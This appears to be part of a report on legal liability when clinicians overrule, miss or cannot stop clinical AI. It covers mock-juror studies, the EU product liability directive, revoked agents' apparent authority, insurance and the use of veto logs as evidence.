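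A union contract binds only the employer that signed it, so it can't make a vendor add a stop button, and a dispute over it can take months to resolve. But a union can bargain over whether the hospital buys software without one, and it can do so before Congress or the EU settles the question. The Right to Override Act would leave such contracts in place, including any that give nurses stronger rights than the bill does.

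## Who is liable when a veto is used, missed or impossible?

Courts have decided few cases about injuries involving medical AI, so lawyers mostly apply older rules. An injured patient can usually bring three kinds of claim. To win a negligence claim against a clinician, the patient must show that the clinician took less care than a reasonable practitioner would have, and that this caused the injury. A hospital is generally liable for its employees' negligence, and can also be negligent itself, for instance by giving a reviewer far more orders than anyone could check. A product liability claim against the manufacturer depends on whether the product was defective.

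The negligence standard is similar in the United States and Germany, but different people apply it. American jurors weigh the testimony of rival experts, while a German court appoints its own expert, whose opinion is often decisive (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). EU law leaves medical negligence to the member states.

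### The clinician overrules a correct AI

Suppose software warns a doctor that a patient's potassium is too high for lisinopril. The doctor renews the drug anyway, and the patient develops a dangerous heart rhythm. A court would ask whether a careful doctor could have rejected the warning on the information available at the time, because a wrong decision is not negligent in itself. The doctor would have a good defense if a newer test result was normal, but not if they had never opened the record.

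The hospital would be liable for a negligent doctor it employed. It might also be at fault itself if it had tolerated so many false warnings that doctors stopped reading them. The manufacturer is unlikely to be liable unless the screen made the warning easy to miss, because its product worked.

Nobody knows how much weight real jurors will give to an AI's output, so researchers have tested mock jurors. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 members of the public. They read about a radiologist who missed a bleed in a patient's brain, and each got one of five versions of the facts. These are the results for four of them:

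| What participants read about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| It missed the bleed too | 50% |
| It missed the bleed too, and has a stated rate of missed cases | about 33% |
| It found the bleed | 73% |

Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports that participants judged a radiologist more harshly for overruling an AI that had correctly found a bleed than for missing the bleed with no AI involved, a difference of about 17 percentage points. In a second case, about a fatal lung cancer, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer.

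Participants were less harsh when they knew the AI's error rate. This is reasonable, because if only one in ten of an AI's warnings is right, a careful radiologist will reject most of them, and the correct one will look obvious only in hindsight. Jurors also never see the vetoes that worked, because no patient was injured and so no one sued.

How often a radiologist reads a scan can also affect how jurors judge them. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later experiment by the same group, in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who overruled a correct AI. When the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, nearly 75% of jurors found that the radiologist had failed in their duty. The figure fell to 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result.

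The radiologist missed the bleed in both versions, so the second reading protected the radiologist without helping the patient. A hospital that chooses its review procedure mainly to impress jurors may therefore not choose the one that catches the most errors. Doctors may also respond by ordering unnecessary scans, a kind of defensive medicine that worries Michael Bernstein, who led the research.

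### Following or rejecting advice about treatment

Another series of experiments varied whether the doctor followed the AI. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 US adults one of four versions of a story. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment with new groups in the United States and Germany. In their version, an AI system recommends a standard or nonstandard dose of chemotherapy for a patient with ovarian cancer. The doctor accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the patient comes to harm. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

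| AI's recommendation | Doctor's response | 1,202 US adults | 1,358 German adults | 248 German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose | Rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose | Accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose | Rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All three groups gave the lowest rating to the doctor who rejected the AI's recommendation of a standard dose, departing from both the AI and normal practice. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, ratings did not differ significantly between accepting and rejecting it. A doctor who vetoes an unusual recommendation and gives standard care therefore seems to take little extra legal risk. But no group rated a veto significantly better than accepting the AI's recommendation, so a doctor who thought only about lawsuits would have little reason to use one.

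The ratings cover a single cancer case, and even the least popular decision scored above the midpoint of 4. The German physicians came from four academic hospitals and may have less courtroom experience than court-appointed experts. There were also so few of them that the study could have missed a real penalty for rejecting a nonstandard dose.

### The clinician lets a wrong action pass

Suppose an agent proposes the lisinopril renewal and a physician approves it without noticing the potassium result. A court would ask whether a careful reviewer would have caught the problem. The physician could point out that the AI recommended the renewal, but an AI's recommendation would be a poor defense for approving a tenfold overdose, for example. AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) notes that US law generally places liability for negligence on the physician even when AI was involved. Hospitals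 may share that liability, while vendors' liability is limited and varies.

*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer was not liable because its license agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. On that reasoning, a nominal veto can protect a developer even if no doctor could realistically have caught the error.

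The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". The human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot had switched off, so the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had little practice doing. Elish argues that blame fell on the pilots more than on the automation that had left them unprepared.

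A physician who approves 200 orders an hour is similarly exposed to liability. Researchers at Johns Hopkins argued in *JAMA Health Forum* that responsibility "unduly shifts to the human operator" because people assume the operator is in control. Bettelheim reports that they found people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. Prescribers surveyed by LaRocco and colleagues put more responsibility on organizations, but they were judging people like themselves.

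A serious argument for keeping a human accountable is that a patient can complain about a named clinician, question them in court and report them to a licensing board, but can do none of this to a model. In *Principals and Principles* (2025), the chief legal officer of the healthcare company Pearl Health argues for limiting AI to supporting accountable humans until the law catches up. The Federation of State Medical Boards seems to go further. Law360 quotes Ehrenfeld of the American Medical Association (AMA) as objecting that the federation's principles would make the physician solely liable.

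The argument works only if the clinician has a real chance to intervene. Pearl Health accepts this, and says physicians shouldn't be required to use AI that they are accountable for but can't supervise properly. The person who explains a decision also doesn't have to be the one who pays compensation for it. A named clinician could tell the patient what happened, while the hospital or developer paid if its design had made the veto useless.

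### The stop control fails or comes too late

If a nurse presses a pump's stop button and nothing happens, the nurse has probably done nothing wrong. A court would ask whether the hospital had maintained the pump, trained the nurse and provided a backup. For a software agent, the court might ask whether the hospital had ever tested revoking the agent's authority. The manufacturer would face a claim that the control was defective.

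A control can also work as designed but act too slowly. In many US states, the patient would then have to show that a safer design was feasible. In the earlier example of a robot a quarter of a second from an artery, the patient could argue that the manufacturer should have fitted an automatic guard instead of relying on a surgeon's reactions. American claims can also fail because courts disagree on whether software on its own counts as a product, and because federal law blocks many claims about devices that have passed the FDA's strictest form of approval.

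### The EU's new product liability rules

Such claims will soon become easier in the European Union, where the *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law. Member states must put the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The new rules apply to products placed on the market after that date, while older products remain under the 1985 law.

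The patient doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that a defective product caused the injury. Software counts as a product, even if it runs in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A hospital that builds software for its own use may also count as a manufacturer.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider how people will foreseeably use the product and whether it can go on learning after its release. The directive's recitals, which explain how to interpret it, make several points that bear on vetoes:

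- Foreseeable use includes mistakes caused by a lack of concentration. A patient could argue that this covers a reviewer who approves a bad order after hours of good ones.
- A warning cannot make a defective product safe, so an instruction to check every output is not a complete defense.
- If a product exists to prevent harm, as a smoke alarm does, its failure to do so counts toward a finding of defect. The same reasoning should apply to a monitor or a stop button.
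- A product may be defective if it becomes unsafe when it loses its internet connection. This could matter for an agent that keeps acting because news of its revocation never arrived.

Under the directive, a product remains within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. The manufacturer stays liable for defects that arise later from its updates or machine-learning algorithms, so the common defence that the product was sound when sold does not apply to them. If continued learning substantially changes a system, the result counts as a newly supplied product. A system that predates the new rules might therefore come under them if it keeps learning.

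The manufacturer also remains fully liable to the patient when someone else's mistake contributed to the harm. If a defective agent proposes an overdose and a tired physician approves it, the patient can still claim full compensation from the manufacturer. The manufacturer can't exclude this liability by contract, so a license like the one in the Alabama case should not defeat a patient's claim.

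The patient must still prove the defect and its link to the injury, but courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if it refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect, or its role in the injury, is likely. Manufacturers keep some defenses, including that the science of the time could not have revealed the defect. There are no cases under the directive yet, so it is unknown how courts will apply these rules to clinical AI.

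### An agent that acts after its authority has ended

Suppose a hospital dismisses its purchasing manager on Monday, and on Tuesday the manager orders gloves from a regular supplier who hasn't heard. Under the common law, the hospital generally has to pay. The dismissal ended the manager's actual authority, but the manager still had apparent authority, because the hospital had led the supplier to believe the manager could order on its behalf. Apparent authority lasts until the supplier learns of the dismissal or has good reason to suspect it. German law has a similar rule for when someone has told a third party about a power of attorney.

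In the earlier example, the agent was revoked at 10:00, but under some designs a second prescription still went out at 10:05. The pharmacy might have accepted the agent's prescriptions for months, and this one would look no different. By analogy, the hospital could not disown the prescription if the pharmacy did not know about the revocation.

The analogy is imperfect. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it, not as a legal agent. Pearl Health points out that it may be unclear whether the developer, the supplier of the training data or the deployer is the principal, the party for whom the agent acts. A court could avoid both problems by treating the prescription as the hospital's own message, since it arrived under credentials the hospital had issued.

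The rule might protect a pharmacy that believed the prescription was genuine, but a pharmacist must still question a prescription that looks unsafe. American courts have used a related rule to hold hospitals liable for emergency doctors who appeared to be employees but were contractors. An injured patient might make the same argument about a vendor's agent that operates under the hospital's name.

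It is also unclear when a pharmacy has "learned" of a revocation. In Liu, Yu and Zhang's experiment, receivers confirmed notices that never reached the gateways. A court might decide that a pharmacy knew as soon as its computer accepted the notice, even if no pharmacist saw it. Courts don't appear to have ruled on any of this, so hospitals and pharmacies would benefit from defining in their contracts what counts as notice.

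### No clinician was in a position to intervene

In the last phase of the Doctronic contract, physicians would read only 5 to 10% of renewals. If an unread renewal injures a patient, a court would have no individual review to examine, so it would have to ask whether the arrangement was reasonable, including the list of drugs, the rules for escalation and the size of the review sample. The Doctronic physician listed as the prescriber might be liable for taking part in the arrangement, and the company for setting it up.

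James Hennessy, a lawyer at Reed Smith, said in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (2026) that there isn't yet enough case law to know how courts will handle AI agents. He added that physicians remain accountable to state licensing boards, whose rules assume that a licensed professional provides the care.

A product claim fits these cases better, because it doesn't require that a person was careless. In the EU, the new directive would make that claim fairly strong. In most US states, the maker of a prescription drug or device can meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor. That defense makes little sense when no doctor handles the case, but it is unclear whether courts would drop it for an AI prescriber.

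### Who wants whom to pay

The AMA wants liability to fall on whoever controls the risk. In an issue brief, it gives physicians, developers and healthcare organizations separate duties and argues that physicians should not have to protect patients from risks that physicians can't control, according to Vaidya (2026) in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. The AMA also criticizes indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, which can make one party cover another's losses, according to Bruce (2026) in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*.

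In November 2026 the AMA went further and called for laws to shield physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient although the physician used it as intended. Under its proposal, organizations that require physicians to use a product would be responsible for its errors. A shield would keep physicians from taking the blame for a product's errors, but it would also remove one of their reasons to check its output. Because the shield would cover only use "as intended", a physician who approved 200 orders an hour would have no protection if the developer intended physicians to verify each one.

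Hospitals can't see inside AI systems, so they generally want developers to be responsible for monitoring them. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating devices and not to impose monitoring duties out of proportion to a product's risk. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, described "a standoff" between health systems and the leading AI companies over who will control agents and be responsible for them. Anderson said the health system is usually the liable party at present (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*).

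Anderson sees Doctronic's malpractice insurance as a possible way forward and expects more technology companies to accept a share of the liability. The AMA wants the law to require AI companies to carry enough insurance. Insurance makes an injured patient more likely to be compensated, although fault still has to be determined separately. Insurers can also require logs, dose limits or regular audits.

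Setting a price is difficult with so few past claims. If a successful claim cost a hypothetical $200,000 on average, one claim in every 50,000 renewals would use up everything Doctronic earns from them at $4 each. Serious errors therefore have to be very rare, and 250 reviewed cases are far too few to show that they are.

### Veto logs as evidence

A log can record what the AI proposed, what the clinician saw, what they decided and how long they took. A note that a doctor wrote when overruling a warning, such as "potassium normal on repeat test", is far more convincing than the doctor's recollection two years later. The log could also show that a radiologist read a scan before seeing the AI's result, an order that helped the radiologist in the mock trial.

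The same log can hurt a doctor's defense if it shows that the software gave the correct warning and the doctor dismissed it in two seconds. Grayson Baird, a researcher on the mock-juror studies, said that if a doctor wrongly disagrees with AI, "this will be used against you." Approvals also leave evidence, and a physician who approved 4,000 orders in a row will struggle to claim that they examined each one. Because the Right to Override Act has an exception for malpractice cases, it would not keep such records out of court.

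A single entry in a veto log can mislead a jury. Suppose a doctor overruled 100 warnings and was right about 97 of them. The lawsuit will concern one of the other three, and the doctor's best evidence may be the rest of the log. Mock jurors were more lenient when they knew how often the AI was wrong, so they might also be more lenient if they knew how often the doctor was right. But the doctor can show that only if the hospital checked the outcomes of vetoes that nobody complained about.

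Hospitals may hesitate to collect such evidence in case it helps a plaintiff. US federal law partly addresses this by keeping some material that hospitals prepare for patient-safety organizations out of lawsuits, but it doesn't protect the original medical record. A hospital might be able to keep a reviewer's scores on planted errors confidential under this law, but not the log of a real order.

Under the EU's new directive, a court should presume that a product is defective if it lacks a logging function that the law requires. This gives manufacturers a reason to build good logs, but the logs may be stored on the manufacturer's own servers. A hospital should secure access to them in its contract, since its clinicians may need them to show that they pressed stop.
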